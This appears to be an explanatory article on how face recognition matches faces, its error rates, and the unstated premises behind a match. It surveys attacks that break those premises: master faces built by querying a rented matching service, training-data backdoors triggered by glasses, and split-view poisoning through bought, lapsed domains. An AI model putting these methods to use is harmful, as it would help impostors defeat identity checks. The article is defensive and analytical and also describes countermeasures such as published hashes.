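# The hidden premises of face recognition and the attacks that break them

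## How a face recognition system decides that two faces match

Face recognition automatically compares face images to establish whether they show the same person. People use it to unlock phones and approve payments, border agencies use it to check travellers against their passports, and police forces use it to search photograph collections for a suspect. In verification, or one-to-one matching, the system compares a person's face with the single record for the identity they claim. In identification, or one-to-many matching, nobody claims an identity, and the system searches all its records for the face.

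Both tasks usually use the same classical design of enrolling, embedding and comparing faces. At enrolment, a camera captures a person's face and a neural network converts the image into an embedding, a list of numbers (often 512) that is nearly the same for any two images of one person. The system stores this list as the person's template in a reference database that links it to a name or an account. When a face appears later, the network computes a new embedding and the system measures how close it is to the template. The classical design also stores templates in a form the system can compare directly, rather than using a cryptographic scheme that hides the numbers even during comparison.

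Before neural networks, engineers wrote the rules for turning a face into numbers by hand. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes one such method, local binary patterns, which divides the face into a grid, counts small texture patterns in each cell and joins the counts into one long list. Statistical techniques such as principal component analysis can then shorten the list.

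### From the camera to the embedding

A modern system is a chain of several models, each of which depends on the one before. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on complete face recognition systems, describes a typical chain. It starts with an ordinary picture, perhaps of a street, in which a face may be small, tilted or half in shadow. The first neural network, the detector, draws a rectangle around each face and locates five landmarks on it, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth.

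Next, the software aligns the face, using the landmarks to rotate and scale it so that the eyes and mouth always fall in about the same place. Kilany and Mahfouz cite a test in which alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential Google system, from 98.87% to 99.63%, eliminating about two thirds of its errors.

A second network then performs the liveness check, which is meant to distinguish a live face from a photograph, a screen or a mask. If the face fails, the system rejects the attempt. If it passes, a third network computes the embedding. In the chain that Le Roux and colleagues tested, this network takes an aligned colour image of 112 by 112 pixels, which holds 37,632 values, and returns 512 numbers. This discards most of the information in the image, and training aims to make the network discard lighting, pose and expression while keeping what distinguishes one person from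 another. No single number represents a simple feature such as the width of the nose, and the list is useful only in comparison with another list from the same network.

### How the network learns to separate people

Developers train the embedding network on a large collection of face images labelled by identity. During training, each identity has a reference direction in the 512-dimensional space, called its centre. For each image, the training program measures the angle between the image's embedding and every centre. It then computes a penalty, called the loss, that is high unless the embedding is clearly closest to the correct centre, and adjusts both the network and the centres to reduce the loss.

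An ordinary classification loss has a weakness here. Once an image lies somewhat closer to its own centre than to any other, the penalty almost vanishes and training has little left to correct, so images of one person can stay widely scattered. Margin losses deal with this by making the task artificially harder. The best-known example is ArcFace, which Jiankang Deng and colleagues introduced in 2018. For one training image its loss is

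L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ + m)) + Σⱼ e^(s·cos θⱼ) ) ]

where θ is the angle between the image's embedding and the centre of the correct identity, θⱼ is the angle to the centre of another identity j, and the sum runs over all the other identities. The constant s sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The margin m is the essential part: it adds a fixed angle to θ, so the program scores each image as if it lay farther from its own centre than it does.

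An image might be 40 degrees from its own centre and 60 degrees from that of a single rival. Without a margin, the two cosines are 0.77 and 0.50, and with s at 64, a common setting, the loss is almost zero. The usual margin of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, is added to the 40 degrees to make 69. The cosine drops to 0.36, below the rival's 0.50, and the loss rises to about 8.7. Training therefore keeps moving the image towards its own centre until it is closer to that centre than to the rival's by at least the margin. Over millions of images, this produces tight clusters with empty space between them.

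After training, the developer discards the centres and keeps only the network, so the system can handle people who were not in the training collection. Researchers call this open-set recognition. With so many identities to separate, memorising individual faces is a poor way to lower the loss. The network instead learns features that generally differ between people but stay steady across photographs of one person, and these features apply to strangers' faces too. Enrolling somebody new therefore takes one pass through the network and no retraining.

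This generalisation may not work equally well for every group of people, though. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the leading public tests of face recognition, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists under-representation of a group in the training images as one possible reason why an algorithm gives pairs of different people from that group scores that are too high.

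### The score and the threshold

Face recognition systems usually measure how close two embeddings are by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. The system multiplies the two lists of numbers position by position, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and 1 means that both embeddings point in the same direction.

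Suppose that each embedding has only three numbers, that Anna's template is (2, 1, 2), and that a new photograph of her gives (2, 2, 1). The products add up to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Each list has length 3, the square root of 4 + 4 + 1, so the similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or 0.89. If Berta claims to be Anna and her embedding is (2, −2, 1), the products add up to 4 − 2 + 2 = 4. Her list also has length 3, so the similarity is 4/9, or 0.44.

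The system declares a match when the score is above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.60, it accepts Anna and rejects Berta. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.40, the system accepts both, and Berta's acceptance is a false match. If the operator raises it to 0.90, the system rejects both, and Anna's rejection is a false non-match.

In this little example any threshold between 0.44 and 0.89 works perfectly. Real data are less kind. Let Anna return in bad light with the embedding (3, 0, 0), which scores 0.67 against her template, and let her sister try with (2, −1, 2), which scores 0.78. No threshold now admits Anna and keeps her sister out. The operator can only choose which error to have more of, and two rates describe the choice:

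- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts.
- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of one person with himself or herself that the system wrongly rejects.

Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. To estimate both rates, a tester runs the algorithm on many pairs of photographs, some of one person and some of two, and counts the scores on the wrong side of the threshold. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) recommends that the two people in a pair be of similar age, sex and ethnicity, because telling an old man from a young woman is too easy to be informative. These tests cover only zero-effort impostors, people who present their own unaltered faces for comparison with someone else's template.

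A similarity score can be interpreted only by using the error rates measured at the threshold it is compared with. It is not a probability, so a score of 0.89 does not mean an 89% chance that the two images show the same person. As NIST points out, some developers report scores from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, and a threshold that suits one version of an algorithm may be wrong for the next.

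### How accurate current systems are

Lowering a system's false match rate (FMR) raises its false non-match rate (FNMR), so a fair comparison fixes one and reports the other. NIST's strictest one-to-one tests fix the FMR at one in a million and report the FNMR. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026) summarizes the results as of 19 October 2026, when NIST's table listed one algorithm from each of 451 developers. Neurotechnology itself competes in the tests.

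| Images compared | FMR | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, heads turned at least 45° apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Border photo with kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

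The leading algorithm on visa and border photographs wrongly rejects 14 in 10,000 genuine pairs while wrongly accepting one in a million false pairs. Twelve years of ageing barely affects the accuracy of the best algorithms on mugshots. But a buyer may get a much less accurate algorithm than these. The median algorithm wrongly rejects about one in 21 genuine pairs of border photographs. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* covers an earlier 2026 edition of the same test, in which the algorithm ranked 112th out of more than 350 on border photographs had an FNMR of 1.08%, several times the rate of today's leader.

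Image quality matters at least as much as the choice of supplier. No official supervises the kiosk cameras, and many of their photographs show a face tilted down or partly outside the frame. Even the best algorithm rejects one genuine pair in 30 in the kiosk test, although that test allows ten times as many false matches as the border tests do.

The age of the software makes an even larger difference. A 2025 NIST presentation reported an FNMR of 28% for one legacy algorithm at an FMR of one in a million, compared with less than 0.2% for recent ones. Much of the improvement came with neural networks. In NIST's 2018 one-to-many tests, the software failed to return the right face in 0.2% of searches, down from 4% in 2014, and all the top performers used convolutional neural networks, the dominant type in image analysis. According to Liguori's notes on a June 2026 talk, *Session 1 — Benchmarking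 and Evaluation* (2026), NIST computer scientist Patrick Grother gave the example of John Lennon, whose face was missed in 2014 but matched in 2025.

An overall FMR also hides large differences between groups of people. NIST reports results for one algorithm at a single threshold, set for an overall FMR of 3 in 100,000. The algorithm wrongly matched about one pair in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about one pair in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. The photographs were good frontal portraits, so poor image quality does not explain the gap.

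### Why searching a database multiplies false matches

In one-to-one matching an impostor has one chance per attempt to resemble the wrong person. In a one-to-many search the same face has a chance against every template in the database. If the comparisons are independent and each has the same FMR, the probability of at least one false match among N templates is

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

which is close to N × FMR as long as that product is small. NIST gives an example with an FMR of one in 100,000 and 20,000 templates. The product is 0.2 and the exact formula gives 0.18, so nearly one search in five for a person who is not in the database returns somebody anyway.

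With the stricter FMR of one in a million, the same problem appears in larger databases. The last row of the next table uses 12 million identities, the size of the largest database in NIST's one-to-many tests according to the supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026).

| Templates in the database | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
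| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 12,000,000 | 12 | more than 99.99% |

A threshold that works very well at a passport gate would return about a dozen wrong people each time a national database was searched for someone who isn't in it. To cut the chance of any false match in a search of 12 million templates to one in 1,000, the operator would need a false match rate (FMR) of about one in 12 billion per comparison. That requires a much higher threshold, which makes more searches miss a person who is in the database.

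The formula describes the simplest kind of search, which compares the new embedding with every template and sorts the scores. NIST warns that the formula fails for other kinds. Some developers adjust each score based on all the others, and some arrange the templates in a graph so that the search covers only a small part of the database. With certain designs, the rate of false matches may stay roughly flat as the database grows. A buyer therefore has to test the search itself and cannot calculate that rate from one-to-one results.

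Many police searches use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, however low their scores, and an investigator goes through them. If the person in the photograph is not in the database, every face on that list belongs to somebody else, and clearing those people takes a human investigation.

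## From a match score to an identity: the unstated premises

A passport gate opens when its software finds that two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction. The officer watching the gate infers that the traveller is the person named in the passport. In its usual form, this inference has two premises. If the passport is Anna's, the premises are that the new image scored above the threshold against her template, and that images of different people very rarely score so high. The conclusion is that the person at the camera is Anna.

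Both premises can be true while Anna is at home in bed. The inference needs three more:

1. The image from the camera scores above the threshold against the template stored under Anna's name.
2. At this threshold, images of two different people very rarely score so high.
3. The network learned from clean data, so nobody has built an exception to line 2 into it.
4. The template under Anna's name comes from Anna's face, nobody has altered it, and nobody outside the system knows it.
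5. The image is an honest capture, by a trusted device, of the face now in front of it, and the software processes that image as its developer intended.
6. Therefore the person at the camera is, very probably, Anna.

The software reports line 1, and a tester measures line 2 as the false match rate (FMR). Neither the score nor the FMR gives any information about the training, template or input premises (lines 3 to 5).

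### How the inference fails without each premise

We first drop the training premise and suppose that someone has tampered with the training images so that the network places anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses close to Anna. Berta scored 0.44 against Anna's template with her bare face, but she passes when she puts on the glasses. A tester who measures the FMR on ordinary photographs still gets the usual low figure, because nobody in them wears the glasses. Line 2 is therefore still true as a statistic, but we can't use it to judge Berta's match.

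The template premise requires that the stored template be both unaltered and secret. If a database administrator overwrites Anna's template with Berta's numbers, Berta scores 1.00 against it even though the comparison works correctly. If a thief only copies Anna's template, it still produces the same scores, but an impostor can prepare better. The thief can compute a face image that matches the template. With access to the same network, the thief can also search a large photograph collection for a living person who matches. At an FMR of one in a million, a collection of three million strangers should contain about three matches. One of these people could then pass with an unaltered face, even though the training data were clean, the template was intact and the capture was genuine.

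The input premise fails when Berta holds a good photograph of Anna up to the camera. The software then compares two images of Anna and correctly gives them a high score. Testers don't count this as a false match, so this kind of fraud doesn't affect the FMR, however often it succeeds.

The inference depends on these premises, but its conclusion can still be true when one of them fails. Anna may well be standing at the gate on a day when a thief has her template, but the match is no longer good evidence that she is.

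### Why the premises usually hold

In everyday use hardly anyone checks lines 3 to 5, and this causes little trouble because nobody is trying to exploit most mistakes. Suppose a clerk accidentally stores Berta's template under Anna's name. A false acceptance would require Berta to come and claim to be Anna, but she doesn't know that this would work. Instead Anna comes, the gate rejects her, she complains, and the clerk finds the mistake. An accidental fault in a template therefore tends to show up as a false non-match, which people notice and repair. Someone who swaps the template on purpose, however, will arrange for the person whose face matches it to come and claim to be Anna.

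Labelling errors are similar. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2022), a NIST study of twins, used photographs from Twins Days, a festival for twins. Some records listed person A as the twin of B, and B as the twin of C. Some participants had received a new identifier in a later year, so a correct match between two photographs of the same person counted as a false match. These errors made the algorithms look slightly worse than they were, and nobody gained from them.

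Supervision protects the input premise. Many of the other photographs in the study came from immigration desks, where an attendant pointed a webcam at a cooperating traveller. An attendant doing this will also notice a traveller holding up a picture of someone else. Few people have a motive to deceive the system anyway, since nearly every attempt to unlock a phone comes from its owner.

All of these protections weaken together when someone is trying to cause a particular false match. Accidental failures are roughly independent, so two very rarely happen at once, but an attacker who has stolen a template will look for a camera without an attendant.

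### Random pairs and chosen pairs

The FMR covers only the zero-effort impostor, the weakest adversary according to *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik and Hwang, 2026). If such an impostor can try Q different faces, the chance of success is at most about Q × FMR. At an FMR of one in 100,000, five tries give at most about a one in 20,000 chance.

The FMR is an average over pairs of people whom the tester matched up without looking at their scores. An attacker picks a pair for its high score, so what matters is the maximum, and the average is a poor guide to it. Even a crude choice makes a large difference. In the NIST results above, the rate for pairs of Nigerian women over 65 was more than 400 times the overall FMR. An impostor who finds an accomplice of the victim's sex, age and origin already has a higher chance of a match than the average pair, without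 using a computer.

How much this matters depends on who comes to the camera. Suppose that a company's door handles a million attempts a year, that 1,000 of them come from people claiming to be someone else, and that the FMR is one in 100,000. If the 1,000 are zero-effort impostors, the door wrongly admits one person in a century. Now suppose that they all use an attack that works in 20% of attempts (its attack success rate). The door wrongly admits 200 people a year, and about one admission in 5,000 is false. The supplier's FMR is still correct, but it covers only zero-effort impostors.

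### Identical twins

Identical twins satisfy lines 3 to 5 and defeat the inference anyway. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms in NIST's one-to-one test on 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins. They set each threshold for an FMR of one in 10,000 among people of the same sex in a general collection of police mugshots. Five of the most accurate algorithms gave these results on the Twins Days portraits:

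| Pair compared | FMR across the five algorithms |
|---|---|
| Two people of the same sex, general mugshots | 0.01% |
| Fraternal twins of different sex | 2.9% to 16.2% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78.3% to 84.8% |
| Identical twins | 99.5% to 99.6% |

The few identical pairs that the algorithms told apart included twins with different face shapes and twins wearing hats. The figures for fraternal twins come from few people, since identical twins made up 90.5% of the Twins Days images. Each pair also posed on the same day, which probably raised the scores. Still, fraternal twins are genetically no closer than other siblings, so sisters of nearly the same age may be a problem too.

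Raising the threshold doesn't help tell identical twins apart. Hanaoka and colleagues found that photos of two identical twins score about as high as two mugshots of one person taken at different times, so a threshold that kept the twin out would also reject the rightful owner too often for the system to be usable. Algorithms that did better on mugshots did no better on twins. A handful had low false match rates for identical twins, but they also failed to match two photos of the same twin.

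One reason may be the low resolution of the image the network receives. Hanaoka and colleagues cite a 2004 patent for a method that could tell twins apart by skin texture. A portrait with at least 120 pixels between the eyes was thought sufficient for that method. The embedding network in the chain that Le Roux and colleagues tested takes an image of the whole face that is only 112 pixels wide. At that size, the pores and fine lines that differ between twins are lost before the network processes the image.

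So the three premises are necessary but not sufficient. Line 2 also has to hold for the people who might stand at this camera and claim this identity, and a general FMR cannot establish that for someone with a twin. A twin who picks up her sister's phone is by definition a zero-effort impostor, and she gets in almost every time.

### Master faces

Few people have a twin, but an attacker can look for a face that resembles many people a little. Biometrics researchers have long known that errors are unevenly distributed across people, and they name the different types after animals. Sheep match themselves well and others poorly, goats are hard to match at all, lambs are easy to impersonate, and wolves are good at impersonating lambs. A master face is an artificial wolf, made to match as many people as possible. An attacker can make one without a picture of the victim or access to the template.

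*On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) describes how earlier groups made master faces. They generated synthetic portraits, used a recognition model to count how many people in a collection each one matched, and repeatedly improved the best ones with an evolutionary search. One group reported that a single face matched 17% to 22% of the people in its test at an FMR of one in 1,000.

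Terhörst and colleagues took the published faces and tried them on six newer models, with three collections of 13,000 to 26,000 images each. At the same FMR the faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of the people, and their scores looked just like those of ordinary impostors. (A person counted as soon as any one of his or her images matched, so chance alone can exceed 0.1%.)

Terhörst and colleagues added a theoretical argument. If a network spread people perfectly evenly, no two people's templates would lie within matching distance of each other, and a master face could at best sit in a gap and match its immediate neighbours. In their illustration, such a face covers 12.5% of people when embeddings have two numbers and lie on a circle, and 7.5% when they have three. As embeddings get longer, the number of people who fit into the space grows exponentially, while the number that one face can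 match grows roughly with the cube of the length. The share covered therefore shrinks towards zero, although Terhörst and colleagues computed it only for embeddings of three to ten numbers and extrapolated from there.

The argument depends on the even spread, and the experiment used faces made for other, older models. Paik and Hwang challenge both points. Their attacker is an ordinary user of the target system who has five to 30 tries, sees only "accept" or "reject", and knows nothing about the victim's face. But many companies rent their face matching from suppliers such as Amazon or Tencent, which publish the names of customers. The attacker can rent the same service and use it to compare any pictures they choose.

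Their coverage idea can be pictured on a sphere, with each person's template as a point. Any face the attacker submits covers a small cap of the sphere and opens every account whose template lies under it. With five tries, the attacker wants the five caps that together cover the most people. Real templates bunch together, so caps over the crowded regions cover more people than random ones. If templates were evenly spread, careful placement would gain little. Paik and Hwang used 93,431 people from a public collection as a sample of the population, grouped their embeddings, and repeatedly chose the cap that added the most people not yet covered. This greedy method is guaranteed to reach at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best coverage that the candidate caps allow.

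A complete table of match scores fixes how the faces lie relative to each other, even though a rented service never returns the embeddings, much as a table of distances between towns fixes a map except for which way is north. If the columns of a matrix A are the hidden embeddings, the table of scores is S = AᵀA, and any square matrix L with LᵀL = S equals A after some rotation or reflection. Rotating or reflecting the sphere doesn't change which points lie under which cap, so the attacker can work with L. Paik and Hwang did this with about $100 of queries to Amazon's service, then used an existing reconstruction method to produce faces for the centres of the caps.

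The next table gives some of their results for five tries, on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of 13,233 photographs. ElasticFace is an open-source model.

| Target | FMR | Success with random faces | Success with master faces | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 1 in 10,000 | 0.054% | 0.441% | 8.2 |
| ElasticFace | 1 in 100,000 | 0.008% | 0.076% | 9.5 |
| Amazon | 1 in 10,000 | 0.049% | 0.143% | 2.9 |
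| Amazon | 1 in 100,000 | 0.007% | 0.046% | 6.6 |

The ratio of 9.5 is the highest in the study, but it is unreliable. A success rate of 0.076% means ten photographs at most, and the measured rate fell to 0.049% with ten tries instead of five, which must be partly noise. The ratios are steadier at an FMR of one in 10,000, between 5 and 8 for ElasticFace and between 2 and 3 for Amazon. Paik and Hwang attribute Amazon's lower ratios to its undisclosed scoring formula, which they could only approximate. This suggests that a supplier could defend against the attack by adding a little random noise to the scores it returns.

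The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. ElasticFace was one of the models on which the old master faces had failed. When Paik and Hwang made faces on their own model and tried them on Amazon's service at an FMR of one in 10,000, five tries succeeded against 0.039% of the photographs, slightly below the random baseline. This fits Terhörst and colleagues' finding that master faces transfer poorly between models. But an attacker can now tailor them to the target model for the price of a subscription.

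The absolute risk to one person stays small. With five tries at an FMR of one in 100,000, master faces raise the chance of getting into a given ElasticFace account from one in 12,500 to about one in 1,300. A system that searches all its enrolled people for a match is another matter, because the attacker doesn't care whose account opens. Putting the five-try success rates at an FMR of one in 100,000 into the earlier formula for database searches, in place of the FMR itself, gives the chance of opening at least one account:

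| People enrolled | Random faces, ElasticFace | Master faces, ElasticFace | Master faces, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008% | 0.076% | 0.046% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | 53% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 55% | 99.9% | 99% |

An operator who tolerates a 1% chance of a wrong admission could enrol about 125 people if all impostors were zero-effort, but only 13 if an attacker used master faces. Both numbers are low for an office building, which is a reason to also ask employees for a badge.

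These figures describe only the comparison step. Paik and Hwang fed digital images straight to the models and did not attack a working system. To get through a real door, an attacker would have to show the synthetic face to a camera or inject the image into the system after the camera. The input premise would therefore still have to fail, and a liveness check or a guard may prevent that. A guard might do this well, because the master faces made for Amazon's service look like white men but matched women and people of other ethnic groups. A person comparing the two pictures would often see the mismatch immediately.

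### Who first spelled the premises out

In 2001, Nalini Ratha, Jonathan Connell and Ruud Bolle of IBM made most of this explicit in *Enhancing Security and Privacy in Biometrics-Based Authentication Systems*. Using fingerprints as their main example, they drew a biometric system as a chain and marked eight points where someone could attack it. Four are between the body and the comparison: a fake finger on the sensor, an old recording replayed to bypass the sensor, a subverted program for extracting features, and false features inserted after extraction. Two involve the stored templates, which an attacker can alter in the database or on their way to the comparison. The remaining two are a corrupted matching program and an overridden final decision.

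All of these except the two attacks on templates break the input premise in the wide form given above, which includes the software. The paper treated secrecy separately, as a problem of replacement, since people can change a stolen password but not a finger. The eight points don't include training data, and in 2001 there was little reason to include them, because fingerprint programs mostly used rules written by engineers to compare the places where ridges end or fork.

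Once systems learned their rules from examples, attackers could target the examples too. Battista Biggio and colleagues at the University of Cagliari applied this idea to biometrics, notably in a 2015 review, *Adversarial Biometric Recognition*. They described attackers by their goal, their knowledge of the system and the data they can change during learning or use. Their two worked examples were a more effective fake face and an attack that exploits a system's automatic template updates to gradually corrupt the victim's template. Besides the break-in points shown in the 2001 diagram, this framework also covers systems that work exactly as designed but learn the wrong thing.

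### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts similar concerns into law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the safeguards must address poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err (adversarial examples), confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model. Poisoning corresponds to the training premise and adversarial examples to part of the input premise, while confidentiality attacks relate to the secrecy of templates. Template replacement is not on the list, and an employee with legitimate access to the database is hard to describe as an "unauthorised third party".

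The bigger limitation is which systems count as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists three high-risk biometric uses: remote identification, categorisation of people by sensitive attributes, and emotion recognition. Remote identification means recognising people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, as when cameras search a crowd. The annex expressly excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. Face unlocking on a phone, a bank's selfie login and a one-to-one comparison with a passport therefore fall outside these entries, although impersonators have the most to gain from attacking such systems.

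Article 15 doesn't apply yet, even to the systems it covers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for everything in Annex III. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force could run an unchanged crowd-search system for more than three years from now before Article 15 applied to it.

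The delay is due to missing technical standards. Companies that follow the EU's official standards can presume that they comply with the law, but most of those standards don't exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies have missed two deadlines and published one standard, on quality management for providers.

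## Clean training data: accidental errors and deliberate ones

Face recognition training assumes that no one who chose the images or labels had an interest in the model's errors. For example, a film studio might release a still, a news editor might crop it, and a researcher might save it under an actor's name, all without caring which mistakes a model would later make.

Every large face collection contains errors, so the premise of clean training data is only that nobody planted any of them deliberately. A network can tolerate hundreds of thousands of accidental wrong labels, but an attacker may need only a thousand deliberate ones to cause a chosen error.

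### How many labels are wrong

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise*, cleaned large samples of two popular public collections by hand. MS-Celeb-1M holds about 10 million pictures of 100,000 celebrities, which its makers got from search engines and deliberately left uncleaned. MegaFace holds 4.7 million pictures from the photo site Flickr, labelled by a program that grouped similar faces and treated each group as one person. Cleaning left 1.76 million of the 3.7 million pictures sampled from MS-Celeb-1M and 1.5 million of the 2.7 million sampled from MegaFace.

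The bad pictures made the networks less accurate. Wang and colleagues trained networks on each version and tested them by searching for faces among a million others. With an early margin loss, the network trained on the 1.76 million clean pictures put the right person first in 73.5% of searches, compared with 70.6% for the one trained on the whole sample of 3.7 million. It took 8.6 million raw pictures to slightly exceed the clean set's result, at 74.0%.

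Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of labeling error. In a label flip, a picture of Anna is labeled as Berta, who is also in the collection. An outlier is a picture that shows someone who isn't in the collection, or no face at all. Label flips did more damage, probably because they contradict what the network learns from Anna's other pictures and from Berta's.

Later collections are cleaner. *WebFace260M* (2022) describes a program that cut 260 million celebrity pictures to 42 million, with an estimated error rate below 10%, which still allows up to four million bad pictures. In *Different Defects, Different Effects* (2026), Dias, Pinto and colleagues audited the 5.2 million pictures in MS1MV3, a cleaned descendant of MS-Celeb-1M. Their software found 1,887 cases of one person listed under two or more identities, and about 51,000 cartoons, drawings, paintings and statues. About 15%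 of the pictures were near-copies of others.

Correcting these errors hardly changed accuracy. The average on five benchmarks rose from 97.20% to 97.27% when Dias and colleagues removed the near-copies, and to 97.23% when they either merged the split identities or removed the statues and drawings. With only two training runs per version, the smaller gain could be due to chance. The corrections improved training speed more clearly, as each of the three let training reach the old accuracy in 22% to 24% fewer steps.

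### Why scattered errors mostly cancel

During training, each picture pulls the network towards placing that face near the centre of the identity on its label. Suppose a collection holds 100 pictures of Anna, 20 of which each carry a different wrong name. The 80 correctly labelled pictures all pull towards Anna's centre, while the other 20 pull in unrelated directions. If every pull has a strength of one unit, the 80 add up to 80 units, but 20 pulls at right angles to one another add up to only √20, or about 4.5. The network can lower its loss on the mislabelled pictures only by memorising them one at a time.

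Now suppose that all 20 mislabeled pictures show Anna in the same unusual glasses and carry Berta's name. Their pulls add up to the full 20 units, and the 80 correct pictures do little to counteract them because nobody in them wears the glasses. The model can lower its loss on all 20 pictures at once by learning that whoever wears these glasses is Berta, which turns the planted pattern into a backdoor.

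Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, showed that random labelling errors can largely cancel out even when they far outnumber correct labels. They trained networks to read handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. On average, 11 of every 101 labels were correct and each of the nine wrong digits had 10, yet the best network still read more than 90% of new digits correctly. Errors that favoured some wrong labels over others did little extra harm until the most common wrong label became about as frequent as the correct one. But Rolnick and colleagues assumed that wrong labels come from a random process, not an adversary.

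Faces are less forgiving than digits. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Validation-Free Intrinsic Quality Estimation for Large-Scale Face Recognition Datasets*, took WebFace12M, a collection of about 12 million pictures, and gave a growing share of them the name of a random other person in it. A network trained on each version gave these results:

| Labels flipped | Verification accuracy |
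|---|---|
| 0% | 94.37% |
| 2% | 94.32% |
| 5% | 94.21% |
| 10% | 93.45% |
| 20% | 90.76% |
| 40% | 72.01% |

In the 2% row, about 240,000 labels were wrong, which lowered accuracy by a twentieth of a percentage point. Even with 20% of the labels flipped, the network was slightly more accurate than one trained on a third as many pictures with no added errors. Wang and colleagues saw accuracy fall faster in experiments that used a smaller collection, older loss functions and a test that involved searching among a million faces. Chen and colleagues warn that real errors are less random than the ones they added, because people who look alike get mixed up more often.

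Deliberate errors can do harm in much smaller numbers than accidental ones. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) replaced 1,000 of the roughly 400 million pictures used to train a model to match pictures with captions, or one in 400,000. The model then misclassified a picture of their choice as they intended in 60% of cases. The rate may differ for face recognition, but an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss such an attack, just as it would miss the glasses.

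### Buying a place in the collection

Carlini and colleagues mainly studied how an outsider could get pictures into a collection. Because of copyright, privacy and storage costs, many collections consist only of links with labels. Users have to download the pictures from the original websites, often years later. By then some owners have let their domain names lapse, and a stranger can buy these names and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the curator saw one picture and the later downloader gets another. The buyer can't change the labels, but can choose domains whose pictures have labels that suit the attack.

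The datasets they examined included three face collections. They counted a domain as expired if lookups from two data centres all failed to find it in both May and August 2022.

| Collection | Pictures | On expired domains | For sale for $1,000 in total | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17%, about 4,400 pictures | at least 3 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61%, about 600 pictures | at least 7 |
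| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32%, about 190 pictures | at least 15 |

To count the downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains per collection and logged the requests for a year, answering each with an error message. They counted a computer as a downloader only if it requested at least 90% of the pictures on these domains. Someone who buys a lapsed domain can therefore still supply pictures to people who train on these collections, unless those people downloaded the pictures before the purchase.

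Carlini and colleagues searched two collections of captioned pictures and found no sign that anyone had used the trick. The closest case was a domain whose new owner served advertisements. They do not report a similar search of the face collections.

The expired shares have probably grown since 2022, because links keep going dead. But MS1MV3, the collection that Dias and colleagues audited this year, contains the cropped faces themselves, so the new owner of a website can't change them. *Masked Face Recognition Challenge* (2021) reports that WebFace260M was built by searching Google Images for four million celebrity names and saving the results. To get a picture into that collection, an attacker would have had to publish it under one of those names before the search.

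The picture would also have had to survive the cleaning. *Towards Large-scale Masked Face Recognition* (2023) describes a typical method: train a network on the collection, average the embeddings under each name, delete the pictures whose embeddings are far from the average, and repeat. This works well against isolated errors, but may work less well against a coordinated group of pictures, because the group pulls the average towards itself and the network has learned from those same pictures.

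### What a matching hash proves

The standard defense against split-view poisoning is for the curator to publish a cryptographic hash with each link. A hash is a short string computed from an image file, and altering a single pixel changes it completely. The downloader recomputes the hash and discards any picture whose hash doesn't match.

FaceScrub and PubFig come with hashes, but VGG Face doesn't. For each of the first two, Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts and found only one that could check the hashes. For PubFig, the user has to run the check separately. After they warned the maintainers, six large collections of captioned pictures began to publish hashes, and the most popular download tool for these collections now has an option to check them.

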